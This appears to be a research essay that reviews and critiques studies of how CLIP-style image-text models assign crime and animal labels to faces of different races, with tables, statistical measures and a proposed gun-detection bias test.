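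Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, suggest a reason. They morphed photographs of people who identified as Black, Asian or Latino in small steps into photographs of people who identified as White. As the faces of Black men turned into those of White men, the average similarity to the "Black" label changed with the mixture, while the similarity to "White" hardly changed and stayed close to the similarity to "person". Across all the series, an image's similarity to "person" correlated with its similarity to "White" at 0.60 to 0.82, but with its similarity to the other race labels at only 0.11 to 0.40. Captions on the web probably mention that someone is White much less often than that someone is Black or Asian. If so, "White" adds little to "person", and "criminal" can more easily score higher than it.

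This explains much of OpenAI's table. As expected, White and Middle Eastern faces had high crime rates and East Asian faces had a very low one. But it doesn't explain the 24.4% crime rate for Indian faces, for which Wolfe and Caliskan's model chose the plain caption over a race caption less than 1.5% of the time. Either CLIP placed Indian faces close to the crime words, or the model and wording in OpenAI's test behaved differently from those in the later one.

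A researcher could avoid the problem by leaving race out of the labels, as in a later test where "human being" was the only benign label.

### Repetitions with other models

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) repeats the test with a different CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and the same three groups of labels. It criticizes OpenAI's description for lacking detail and for leaving unclear whether OpenAI had put the labels into sentences. The repeat test used "a photo of a" followed by the label.

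Researchers on *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of choosing training data for CLIP-style models, tested two of their own models. They made an important change to the design by offering the crime labels and the animal labels in separate runs, each time alongside the race-and-gender labels. This way, the animal labels could not reduce the number of faces given crime labels, or the reverse. One model was trained on web images in which the researchers had blurred the faces, and the other was also trained on outside collections with unblurred faces.

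The crime rates on FairFace in all four tests were:

| Group | OpenAI's 2021 test | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Model trained on blurred faces | Model with unblurred faces added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 26.9% | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 2.7% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 8.8% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| Black | 16.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 4.8% | 14.3% | 22.9% |
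| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 30.9% |

In three of the four tests, White faces received crime labels much more often than Black faces. In the model trained on blurred faces, the gap was about 20 points with no animal labels on the list, so competition from animal labels cannot explain it, though competition from race names still could. The ViT-B/16 results fit the race-name explanation better than OpenAI's own results do, because the rate for Indian faces is low and only White and Middle Eastern faces exceed 5%. These are also the two groups to which Wolfe and Caliskan's model most often assigned the plain "person" caption.

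With the model trained on unblurred faces, East and Southeast Asian faces had the highest rates instead of the lowest, and Black faces had slightly higher rates than White ones. The researchers found that the direction of the difference between Black and White faces also depended on the model in UTKFace, another collection of faces. The model trained on blurred faces gave crime labels to 16.1% of White and 6.8% of Black faces, while the other model gave them to 10.8% of White and 12.8% of Black faces.

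Weaker race recognition may be part of the reason. On FairFace, the model with unblurred faces was worse at telling White from non-White faces (76.5% accuracy, against 86.4%), and its crime rates averaged about 24% across the seven groups, compared with 13% for the other model. This would fit if crime labels score highest more often when a model is less certain about race. But on UTKFace the two models were almost equally accurate (86.1% and 86.2%), and the model with unblurred faces still had higher crime rates for every group except White. Accuracy is a crude guide, though, because it doesn't measure how far a race label outscored the others.

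OpenAI's finding about animal labels did not recur. In ViT-B/16, an animal label won for only 0.2% of Black faces, compared with 14.4% in the 2021 test, and no group in *DataComp* exceeded 0.2%. The separate runs cannot explain the low figure in *DataComp*, because removing the crime labels could only have raised it. Wording may explain the difference. The ViT-B/16 team also tried the labels without a sentence around them and found that CLIP classified the images much less accurately, but did not report how often the animal labels won.

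Al Sahili and colleagues more recently ran a crime and animal test on two CLIP models and four OpenCLIP models. On FairFace, each model assigned crime labels to between 3% and 13% of the images and animal labels to at most 1%. Their measure of racial disparity doesn't show which group has the higher rate. It divides the higher rate by the lower one for each pair of groups, subtracts 1, and averages the results. Applied to the crime rates in OpenAI's table, the measure gives about 4.5, and three quarters of that comes from the six pairs that include East Asian faces, because their rate was so low. A high score is therefore possible whether the Black rate is above, below or equal to the White rate.

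### The photographs and the race categories

All these tests have the same weakness as Hamidieh and colleagues' study, which is that FairFace's images are not matched. Pose, lighting and expression vary, and Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels. FairFace's crops remove most of the setting, but hair, clothing and camera quality can still differ between groups.

They balanced the collection in a way that makes such differences more likely. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped collecting photographs from the United States and European countries. White faces are therefore more likely than other groups' faces to come from those countries, and people in different countries may photograph each other on different occasions and with different cameras. A collection this large largely averages out random differences between photographs, but not systematic differences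 between countries.

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) measured how close CLIP placed 18,000 artificial faces to words for traits such as warmth and competence. The faces varied independently in race, gender, age, smiling, lighting and pose. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Expression had an especially large effect on the scores of Black women, who had the lowest competence scores of any group with the deepest frown and the highest with the broadest smile. Age trends that were clear for Black women in the artificial faces did not appear in the FairFace photographs.

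Hausladen and colleagues tested only one CLIP model and did not use crime words. But if frowning affects a face's score for "criminal" as smiling affects its score for "competent", a modest difference in how often each group smiles in the photos could create a racial gap in crime labels or hide one.

The race categories are other people's judgements. Three paid online workers classified each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted a race when at least two agreed. If all three disagreed, three more workers tried, and the researchers discarded the picture if those workers could not agree either. The researchers then trained a model on the results and rechecked by hand the faces where its predictions differed from the workers' judgements. Perceived race is arguably the right thing to record for a test of stereotypes, because people apply stereotypes based on how someone looks. But this procedure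 removes some of the faces that are hardest to classify. Race labels therefore probably score highest more often on the remaining faces than they would on a random set of photographs, so crime labels score highest less often.

### The test as an experiment on label design

Radford and colleagues used the race table to find out whether degrading labels fell more heavily on some groups than on others, and whether the choice of labels changed the result. They did not offer it as a score for stereotypes. According to the model's description on Hugging Face's *clip vit base patch32* page, CLIP's biases can depend significantly on which categories a user includes or leaves out.

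The test is well designed for showing how the choice of labels affects the results. Both runs use the same faces, so it matters little that the photographs were uncontrolled. Both also include the race names among the competing labels. The only difference is the added label "child", so it must have caused the fall from 32.3% to 8.7% among people under 20.

The test is less informative about which groups would most often receive degrading labels in practice. With this list, some groups received them much more often than others, but someone who builds a photo search or security camera system will write a different list, probably without 14 race-and-gender labels, and the ranking of the groups may change.

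Adding the label "child" worked because it described something obvious that the other labels missed, but it did almost nothing for adults. Among people in their forties, the share given a crime or animal label fell only from 18.5% to 18.2%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that better labels would solve the problem in general.

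## Crime labels on standardised portraits across fourteen models

The FairFace photographs in OpenAI's test differed in much more than race, and its labels included the names of races as alternatives to the crime labels. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) used studio portraits instead and left race out of the labels.

The 597 portraits come from the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists built for experiments. They show 197 Black, 183 White, 109 Asian and 108 Latino volunteers, who reported their own race and gender from a short list. Everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt.

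Birhane and colleagues used eight labels: OpenAI's four animal labels, its three crime labels and "human being". They put each label into the phrase "A photo of a …" and recorded which one scored highest for each portrait. "Human being" is the only benign label, so a portrait gets an insulting one unless "human being" scores highest.

The test covered fourteen OpenCLIP checkpoints, which are saved copies of trained models. They span five designs, and each was trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B, public collections of about 400 million and 2 billion captioned web images. Only three of the designs were trained on both datasets, so only those three can be used to measure the effect of a larger dataset. ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32 have about 150 million parameters each (the numbers that training adjusts) and divide pictures into squares 16 and 32 pixels wide, respectively. ViT-L-14 has 428 million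 parameters.

### How often "criminal" won

Each cell gives the share of portraits labelled "criminal" with the smaller dataset, then with the larger one:

| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89.0% → 49.5% | 99.5% → 79.6% | 12.4% → 77.4% |
| Latino men | 84.1% → 38.5% | 98.1% → 51.0% | 1.9% → 71.2% |
| White men | 62.6% → 26.9% | 89.2% → 33.3% | 8.1% → 61.3% |
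| Asian men | 41.8% → 9.6% | 88.9% → 9.6% | 0.0% → 28.8% |
| Black women | 43.8% → 32.7% | 81.5% → 8.2% | 21.2% → 41.3% |
| Latina women | 20.5% → 14.3% | 16.1% → 0.9% | 3.6% → 39.3% |
| White women | 12.8% → 21.1% | 9.4% → 0.6% | 2.2% → 23.3% |
| Asian women | 7.5% → 1.8% | 10.5% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 7.0% |

The most consistent result is that Black men had the highest rate of "criminal" labels among men, and Black women the highest among women, with every design and both datasets. This is stronger evidence of a link between Black faces and "criminal" than anything in the FairFace tests. It does not amount to twelve independent confirmations, because every model was tested on the same faces and labels and the training data overlap. Birhane and colleagues also write that Black and Latino people had higher rates than White and Asian people in all the models, but their figures show that ViT-L-14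 with the smaller dataset labelled 8.1% of White men "criminal" and only 1.9% of Latino men.

With the larger dataset, the label "criminal" became much more common in ViT-L-14 and mostly less common in the two smaller designs. For one Latino man's portrait, for example, the softmax score for "criminal" rose from 0.11 to 0.64 in ViT-L-14 but fell from 0.79 to 0.21 in ViT-B-16.

*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, concentrated on ViT-L-14 and reported that the rate for Black men rose fivefold with the larger dataset. The 2024 results for the smaller designs show that more web data does not always make such models worse, at least for the word "criminal".

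### "Criminal" replaces "suspicious person"

The 2024 paper also shows how the share of every label changed. For ViT-L-14, the changes in percentage points were:

| Group | "Human being" | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" | All crime labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +1 | +63 | −65 | −1 |
| Latino men | +6 | +69 | −75 | −6 |
| White men | −2 | +54 | −52 | +2 |
| Asian men | +50 | +29 | −79 | −50 |
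| Black women | −15 | +20 | −5 | +15 |
| Latina women | −41 | +36 | +5 | +41 |
| White women | −56 | +21 | +34 | +56 |
| Asian women | +11 | +7 | −18 | −11 |

The last column is derived from Birhane and colleagues' figures, because they do not add up the crime labels. "Thief" and the animal labels did not change, so every portrait no longer labelled "human being" must have received a crime label instead. Some rows are off by a point because of rounding.

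With the larger dataset, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose by 63 points, while the share labelled "suspicious person" fell by almost as much. The overall share given a crime label hardly changed, because it was already at least 78% with the smaller dataset. That overall share rose most for White women.

The 2023 paper reports that "human being" was the top label for 18.6% of all portraits (111 people) with the smaller dataset and 9.4% (56 people) with the larger. Together with the changes by group, and assuming that no portrait had an animal label as its top label, these totals put limits on the combined rate of crime labels. With the smaller dataset, the rate was between 82% and 92% for Black people and between 61% and 72% for White people. With the larger dataset, it was at least 89% for both. The Black–White gap in crime labels therefore shrank by about 21 points, because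 the rate for White women caught up.

The main finding therefore holds for the word "criminal" but not for crime labels as a group. A shift from one crime label to another is weak evidence that the link between race and crime became stronger. "Criminal" is arguably the worse label, since it implies guilt, while "suspicious person" implies only that someone warrants a second look. But OpenAI had grouped the two, and a shop guard might follow a customer because of either.

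The same problem exaggerates some of the improvements in the smaller designs. In ViT-B-32, "criminal" fell by 69 points for Black women, but "suspicious person" rose by 62. The total for all crime labels still fell for every group in both smaller designs, by between 3 points (White women in ViT-B-32) and 65 points (Asian men in ViT-B-32).

For Black women in ViT-B-16, the "criminal" rate falls by 11 points in the first table but rises by about 10 in the paper's list of changes. This is probably because the table averages several checkpoints, while the list compares only two.

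### Gap, ratio and log-odds

Whether ViT-L-14 became more biased against Black people depends on how one compares the groups, even for the single word "criminal". The gap is the difference between two rates, and the ratio is one rate divided by the other. The log-odds difference converts each rate p into ln(p / (1 − p)) and then subtracts. For Black men with the smaller dataset, the converted rate is ln(0.124 / 0.876), or −1.96. For White men it is −2.43, so the difference is about 0.5.

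| Black compared with White | Men, smaller dataset | Men, larger dataset | Women, smaller dataset | Women, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of "criminal" | 12.4% and 8.1% | 77.4% and 61.3% | 21.2% and 2.2% | 41.3% and 23.3% |
| Gap | 4 points | 16 points | 19 points | 18 points |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Log-odds difference | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Among men, the gap quadruples with the larger dataset, while the ratio shrinks. The ratio cannot grow much once the label is common. If 61% of White men are labelled "criminal", even a rate of 100% for Black men would give a ratio of only 1.6. The ratio also depends on whether one counts the men who received the label or those who avoided it. White men avoided it 1.05 times as often as Black men with the smaller dataset and 1.7 times as often with the larger, so by that ratio the disparity grew. The log-odds difference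 has the same size whichever outcome one counts.

The gap matters most to the people in the pictures, because it is how many more Black men than White men per hundred would get the label. The log-odds difference is a better measure of the strength of an association. If a caption's similarity to every face rises by the same amount, both groups' rates rise and the gap can widen or narrow, but the log-odds difference stays roughly the same. The raw similarities would be better still, because they don't depend on the other labels.

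The evidence that the racial difference grew is weak by any of these measures. The database has only 93 Black and 93 White men. A gap of 4 points is about as large as its standard error, and the growth from 4 to 16 points is about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two models' errors as independent. Among women, none of the three measures grew, although the rate of 2.2% for White women represents only two people. The rise in "criminal" for Black men is statistically significant, as Birhane and colleagues say, but the rate for White men also rose, by 53 points, so the rise for Black men alone doesn't show that the difference between the two groups grew.

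### What studio portraits fix, and what they may add

Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink (2015), in *The Chicago face database*, describe how they made the first 158 portraits. Correll and Wittenbrink had earlier helped create the shooter task, and they wanted faces that experimenters could compare fairly. The volunteers, aged 18 to 40, sat at a fixed distance from the camera, in front of a white cloth and under three lamps. The team chose pictures in which the head was straight and both ears were visible. They digitally removed earrings, piercings and facial hair, made the faces roughly the same size and evened out the colour.

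These steps remove several problems with FairFace. A group can no longer have a higher rate of crime labels because its pictures include more children, who often received such labels in OpenAI's test, or because its members smile less or stand in worse light.

The portraits still aren't strictly matched, because the Black and White volunteers are different people. Birhane and colleagues report preliminary signs that scores for "criminal" were highly correlated with the width of the face relative to its height and with cheekbone prominence. If these features differ on average between the groups in the database, some of the racial gap may come from face shape. The database includes such measurements for each person, so researchers could check this.

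Standardising the pictures may also have created a problem, because a frontal view of an unsmiling person against a plain background, with both ears showing, looks much like a police booking photograph. If the training data contained many booking photographs with captions about crime, the format alone could make a model more likely to label any portrait "criminal". That would help explain how a model could give the label to 99.5% of Black men and 89% of White men. The resemblance is imperfect, since the Chicago portraits have a white background and US guidance for mugshots calls for medium grey, according to Rubinfeld and Wilson in *Gray Calibration of Digital Cameras to Meet NIST Mugshot Best Practice*. Passport photographs also have the same pose, and their captions presumably don't mention crime.

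There is some evidence that presentation alone can have this kind of effect. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) describes an experiment with a photograph of a man and a woman and the labels "male", "female", "missing person" and "suspected murderer". Drawing a circle around either person made CLIP more likely to choose one of the last two labels. The suggested explanation is that the training data include police footage and missing-person reports in which people were circled. The experiment used only one randomly chosen picture, and adding a circle is different from using a white background, but the people in the picture were the same with and without the circle.

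A booking-photo effect would raise the rate of "criminal" labels for every group, so it could not by itself explain why Black portraits had the highest rates. It could still change the size of the gap. The gap must be small when both rates are near zero or near 100%, and the format may move the rates into the middle. The format may also affect one group more if the booking photographs in the training data mostly show that group.

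Uniform portraits also make the results unstable, because nearly identical pictures get nearly identical scores, and a small change in how well two captions fit can flip most of the labels at once. In ViT-L-14, if the scores follow a normal curve, the rise from 12.4% to 77.4% for Black men corresponds to a shift of about 1.9 standard deviations of that group's scores. For White men, the shift is about 1.7. The larger dataset therefore seems to have moved "criminal" closer to both groups by similar amounts relative to the spread of their scores. Ma and colleagues warn that stimuli with artificially little variation can make effects look larger or smaller than they are.

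### The defence of default settings

Birhane and colleagues write that the models' brittleness "certainly allows for trivially flipping the results", for example by choosing other labels, a synonym for "human being", another sentence form or another design. They expect that even a small rewording, such as replacing "a photo of" with "a picture of", would change the figures, and they leave that test to others.

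They say they did not go looking for a bad result. They copied OpenAI's seven offensive labels word for word, followed OpenCLIP's example code, and chose carefully controlled portraits. They argue that even with these standard choices, harmful effects of the larger dataset were hard to avoid.

Using the example code's default settings is a good answer to a suspicion of cherry-picking, and users who follow that code will get similar behaviour. But the defaults are still only one arbitrary set of choices, and copying them does not make the result robust. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) reports that the choice of sentence form causes substantial swings in CLIP's accuracy, even after further training on a few examples. The crucial eighth label, "human being", was also the team's own addition rather than a default. It may be an awkward one, since people rarely caption a portrait "a photo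 of a human being". If the phrase fits portraits badly, a crime label can score highest without fitting well.

The claim that dataset size caused the changes is weaker still. With the same defaults, the smaller designs moved in the opposite direction. The datasets also differ in quality, because the makers of LAION accepted looser matches between image and caption for the larger collection (a minimum CLIP similarity of 0.28 instead of 0.30). Training length differed too. The smaller-data version of ViT-L-14 went through its 400 million pairs 32 times, or about 13 billion examples, while the checkpoint name of the larger-data version indicates 32 billion. Isolating the effect of dataset size would require training several models on random samples of different sizes from one collection, for the same number of steps.

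Another concern is that the portraits may have been in the training data. Psychologists have downloaded the Chicago database thousands of times, and copies may well have ended up on web pages with captions about stereotypes or crime. Birhane and colleagues mentioned this possibility but did not check it.

Crime words can also be compared with other descriptions of people instead of a single benign label. Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* with SteerViT, a newer kind of model that highlights the part of a picture that best fits a phrase. They showed it four people of different races in a grid. When the people were computer-generated and identical except for race, SteerViT picked out the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupations (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 17.2). Occupations are a better baseline than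 "human being" because "the thief" and "the nurse" both describe what someone does. SteerViT already favoured the Black person for occupations, so comparing its results for crime words with chance would have counted that preference as a link with crime.

Like zero-shot classifiers, SteerViT is forced to choose, because its softmax always distributes a total of 1 across the image, even when nothing in it matches the phrase. Azizi and colleagues tested whether its output could distinguish phrases it should act on, such as "the police officer" when one is visible, from phrases it should reject, such as "the criminal" or an object that is absent. It did barely better than chance. After they added an option to abstain and trained the model to use it, the separation was almost perfect. The Chicago test has no such option, so a top score for "criminal" cannot show that a model would assign the label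 if it could abstain.

### Model size, data size and data source

Al Sahili and colleagues, who ran the crime and animal test on FairFace described in the previous section, set out to separate the effects of model size, dataset size and dataset source. They also used PATA, a set of 4,934 images of people in settings such as offices and laboratories. On their ratio-based measure of racial disparity, a value of 2 means that one group typically received crime labels at three times the rate of the other.

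| Model | Training pairs | FairFace: crime rate | FairFace: disparity | PATA: crime rate | PATA: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million (OpenAI) | 8% | 1.81 | 3% | 3.59 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million (OpenAI) | 13% | 5.28 | 5% | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million (LAION) | 6% | 1.64 | 8% | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 2 billion (LAION) | 5% | 1.30 | 7% | 1.34 |
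| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million (LAION) | 3% | 2.76 | 8% | 2.18 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion (LAION) | 3% | 4.02 | 7% | 4.64 |

The larger OpenCLIP model had higher disparity in all four comparisons. The larger dataset raised disparity in every comparison except ViT-B/32 on FairFace. In OpenAI's CLIP, the larger model had more disparity on FairFace and less on PATA. These results support the conclusion that the effect of model size depends on the data, but they contradict the paper's statement that every measure got worse with more data.

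The audit's claim about data source is also doubtful for crime labels. According to the abstract, LAION data lead to more racial disparity than OpenAI's data at the same model and dataset size. But OpenAI's models had the higher disparity for crime labels in three of the four matched comparisons, including both on FairFace. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) contradicts the abstract by summarising the audit as finding CLIP more racially biased, and the table supports that reading better.

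When the dataset grew, the crime-label rate of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 stayed at 3% on FairFace and fell from 8% to 7% on PATA, whereas "criminal" alone rose by an average of 37.5 points on the Chicago portraits in the same design. Al Sahili and colleagues count the crime words together, so a swap between "criminal" and "suspicious person" would not appear in their figures. Their steady rates fit the idea that much of the Chicago increase came from such a swap, on one kind of photograph.

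The overall rates also differ, with 3% of FairFace faces given a crime label and between 80% and 90% of the Chicago portraits. The description of the audit mentions only crime and animal labels for this test, but if those were the only labels, their rates would add up to 100%, and the total is far less than that. The list must have included other labels, most likely OpenAI's race-and-gender names.

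Ratios are unstable when labels are this rare. FairFace has about 1,560 pictures per race in this audit. If 0.5% of a group's pictures get a crime label, that is about eight pictures, and losing four of those labels would have changed every ratio involving the group by a factor of two. On the Chicago portraits, the measure is undefined for ViT-L-14 with the smaller dataset, because no Asian person was labelled "criminal" and the ratio would divide by zero.

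A ratio can also improve after a change that most people would consider harmful. Al Sahili and colleagues tried several ways of reducing bias. One of them, Bias Prompts, removes information about race and gender from the text embeddings. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, it cut the racial disparity on FairFace from 5.28 to 0.98 but raised the share of all faces given a crime label from 13% to 30%. The paper rightly reports both figures, since the disparity alone would have made the method look successful.

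### Why the two label tests rank groups differently

In OpenAI's FairFace test, White faces received crime labels more often than Black faces. On the Chicago portraits, "criminal" went to Black people more often than to White people in every design. Both results can be correct, and they need not even reflect a difference between the models. Suppose a model gives two men these similarities, which are invented:

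| | "Criminal" | The man's own race and gender | "Human being" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| White man | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The Black man's face is slightly closer to "criminal" than the White man's throughout, but the label each man gets depends on the other options in the list. If the list contains "criminal" and the race names, the Black man is labelled "Black man" and the White man "criminal". If "human being" replaces the race names, the Black man is labelled "criminal" and the White man "human being".

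The White man's numbers reflect Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that a plain "person" caption often fits White faces best, so a label such as "human being" may make crime labels less likely for White faces in particular. ViT-L-14 fits this pattern with the smaller dataset, where it labelled at least 56% of White women and at most 35% of Black women "human being". With the larger dataset, it gave few portraits that label, and nearly half or more of those were of Asian men, which doesn't fit the pattern. Leaving out the race names therefore removes one source of distortion, but using a single benign label can introduce another.

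The groups also differ from those in OpenAI's test. Lakshmi, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2021) explain in *The India Face Set* that everyone in the original Chicago database volunteered in the United States, and most of the Asian volunteers have East Asian ancestry. The database has no Indian or Middle Eastern category, and those two groups had some of the highest crime rates in OpenAI's test. The low rates for Asian portraits agree with OpenAI's low rate for East Asian faces, but they can't be extended to Indian faces. Lakshmi and colleagues have since photographed 142 people in India under the same conditions, so researchers could now test Indian portraits too.

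The difference in models is probably not the whole explanation. According to *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), OpenAI ran its test on a ViT-L/14 model, and the 2023 version of the Chicago study included OpenAI's model of that design. That model chose "human being" for only 13.4% of the portraits, so nearly 87% received one of the seven offensive labels. On FairFace, the combined rate had been 30.8% for Black faces and 30.4% for White ones. Changing the labels and photographs can therefore nearly triple the rate within one design. The 2023 paper gives the "criminal" rate for Black men (20.4%) and Black women (22.1%) but not for White people, so it doesn't show whether the ranking changed too.

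The photographs alone do not determine the ranking either. When Azizi and colleagues used FairFace faces, SteerViT picked out the Black person 4.7 points more often for crime words than for occupation words, the opposite of OpenAI's ranking on the same collection. But SteerViT works too differently from CLIP for this result to be conclusive. A direct test would run the same models with both label lists on both sets of photographs, and report the raw similarities alongside the winning labels.

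## What a shooter task for image classifiers would require

Unlike the tests on FairFace and the Chicago portraits, a shooter task for classifiers would have correct answers, because a man in a picture either holds a gun or doesn't. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this kind that shows a CLIP-style model armed and unarmed people of different races. Researchers have tried most of its parts in other studies, and some are hard to get right.

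### Why a "criminal" label is not a false alarm

Calculating sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) requires both a hit rate and a false alarm rate. Since no portrait justifies the label "criminal", every such label could be counted as a false alarm, but this would leave no hit rate. A false alarm rate of 61% is equally consistent with a classifier that cannot distinguish criminals from anyone else (d′ = 0, c = −0.28) and one that distinguishes them easily but assigns the label very readily (d′ = 2, c = −1.28).

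Some tests of vision systems do have correct answers. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well detectors found pedestrians with lighter and darker skin in driving footage. They did worse with darker skin, and neither the time of day nor obstructed views explained the difference. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes a test of 12 models on footage from US police departments. The models had to recognise whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical aid. The best were right about 77% of the time on one-minute clips and the worst 11%, but the weapons were the officers' own. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) presents a British test built from 27 bodycam recordings. Its annotators did not record anyone's perceived race, so nobody can use the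 test to compare errors by race.

The closest study to a shooter task is Fraser and Kiritchenko's *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). They used an image generator to make PAIRS, a set of 200 pictures showing 50 scenes. Each scene has four versions that are as alike as possible, except that the person is a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. In ten of the scenes, the person might be committing a crime or doing something ordinary. For example, someone opening a window could be a burglar or the homeowner, and someone in a ski mask could be a robber or a skier.

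Fraser and Kiritchenko asked four models that answer in words to choose between the two readings, three times per picture. None showed a significant difference between Black and White people. But the test had only 20 pictures of each race, so it could have missed a fairly large difference. If the three answers about a picture usually agree, a model could choose the criminal reading 20 percentage points more often for Black people and the test might still miss it.

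The scenes are deliberately ambiguous, so no answer can be wrong, as with portraits. Fraser and Kiritchenko count a model as unbiased if it declines to choose or if it chooses the same way regardless of the person's race. This standard is sensible for ambiguous pictures, but it cannot separate d′ from c.

Fraser and Kiritchenko also asked the models to describe the pictures and write stories about them. In two scenes, one with a baseball bat and one with a ski mask, mPLUG-Owl mentioned a gun that wasn't there in pictures of Black people. These are false alarms, since anyone can check the pictures for a gun. But in the ski mask scene, another model, miniGPT-4, described only the White man as suspicious. Fraser and Kiritchenko present these as illustrations and do not report how often the models imagined guns for each race.

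### A design for CLIP-style models

A faithful version of the shooter task could work as follows:

1. Take pictures of 20 Black and 20 White men, each in five scenes and with four objects: two different handguns, a phone and a wallet. That makes 800 pictures, half of them with a gun. Every man and every scene appears with every object, so neither race nor background helps to identify it.

2. Offer labels about the object only, such as "a photo of a man holding a gun", "a photo of a man holding a phone" and "a photo of a man holding a wallet". The list should have no crime words and no race names, since race names competed with the crime labels in OpenAI's test.

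3. Calculate a gun score for each picture, which is its similarity to the gun caption minus the higher of its similarities to the other two. If the score is above zero, "gun" is the top label.

4. Repeat this with other wordings, such as "pistol" and "smartphone". Choose the wordings beforehand and report the results for all of them.

5. Fix the threshold for calling an object a gun before running the test, using pictures of other men. It can be zero or some other value, but it must be the same for Black and White men.

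6. Check that the model can identify the objects on their own, without anyone holding them. Then show it the same men with empty hands, to see whether the gun score differs by race when there is no object at all.

7. Calculate hits, false alarms, d′ and c for each race, and report the average gun scores too.

Phones and wallets are good choices because they are easy to mistake for guns. *Improving video surveillance systems in banks using deep learning techniques* lists both among the objects most likely to be confused with a pistol, along with selfie sticks and money.

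The men's posture also has to be the same across racial groups. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) describes gun detectors that work better when they use the position of the holder's body. Posture is a legitimate cue for such a detector, but if the Black men in a test happened to raise their arms more often, the results would differ by race even if the detector responded only to posture.

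### A worked example

Suppose a classifier produces these results. The rates are invented:

| Target | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| White men | 0.85 | 0.12 | 2.21 | 0.07 |

The classifier distinguishes guns from harmless objects about equally well in both groups, but it labels objects as guns more readily when Black men hold them. This affects unarmed Black men most, with 20 false alarms per hundred pictures, compared with 12 for the other group.

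If the gun scores follow normal curves with the same spread, we can calculate what would happen at other thresholds. Here the threshold moves by half a standard deviation in each direction:

| Threshold | Black men: hits / false alarms | White men: hits / false alarms | c, Black men | c, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 96% / 37% | 94% / 25% | −0.72 | −0.43 |
| Original | 90% / 20% | 85% / 12% | −0.22 | 0.07 |
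| Higher | 78% / 9% | 70% / 5% | 0.28 | 0.57 |

Both values of c rise by 0.5 with each step. The gap in false alarms shrinks from 12 points to 8 and then to 4, while the ratio grows from 1.5 to 1.7 and then to 1.9. A company could therefore raise the threshold and claim to have halved the racial gap, while a critic could reply that, by the ratio, the disparity had grown. d′ stays the same for each group and the difference in c stays at 0.29, so these are the numbers to compare between models. If the scores do not follow normal curves with equal spread, d′ and the difference in c will also shift somewhat, which is a reason to publish the results at several thresholds.

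The difference in c is easier to interpret for a classifier than for people. When a classifier uses one threshold for everyone, the difference must come from the gun scores, not from a lower threshold for shooting one group. In this example, pictures of Black men score 0.33 standard deviations higher than pictures of White men when the men are unarmed and 0.25 higher when they are armed. The difference in c is the average of these two gaps, 0.29.

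Researchers who study police stops have to infer an officer's threshold from the outcomes. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) does this by comparing decisions made in good and poor visibility, assuming that the groups' underlying risk doesn't change between the two. It suggests auditing AI models similarly, by varying the amount of context in the prompt. Someone testing CLIP can set the threshold and read the scores directly, but the method might help with a commercial system that reveals only its final decisions.

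Comparisons with people are harder because both d′ and c are measured relative to the spread of the evidence. A person's evidence varies partly from moment to moment, even with the same picture, while a fixed model's varies only between pictures. Using more uniform pictures would therefore make the model's d′ and its racial difference in c look larger. In the study by Burd and colleagues, students' criteria differed by only 0.07 between Black and White targets, but that doesn't mean this imaginary classifier is four times as biased as they were.

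The number of men matters as well as the number of pictures. With 200 pictures for each combination of race and armed or unarmed, the difference of 0.29 in c is about 2.6 standard errors if the pictures are independent. But each man appears ten times in each combination, and his build and clothes affect all ten scores. If scores for the same man have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 pictures carry as much information as 71 independent ones, and the difference in c falls to about 1.5 standard errors. The difference of 0.09 in d′ is well within the range of chance either way. Photographing more men would help much more than photographing the same men in more places.

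### Can blur replace time pressure?

A capable model may make no mistakes on clear pictures. In that case d′ and c cannot be computed with the usual formulas, because z is infinite for rates of 0% and 100%. Psychologists make the task difficult for people by setting a deadline, which would have no effect on CLIP. The obvious substitute is to blur the pictures or lower their resolution.

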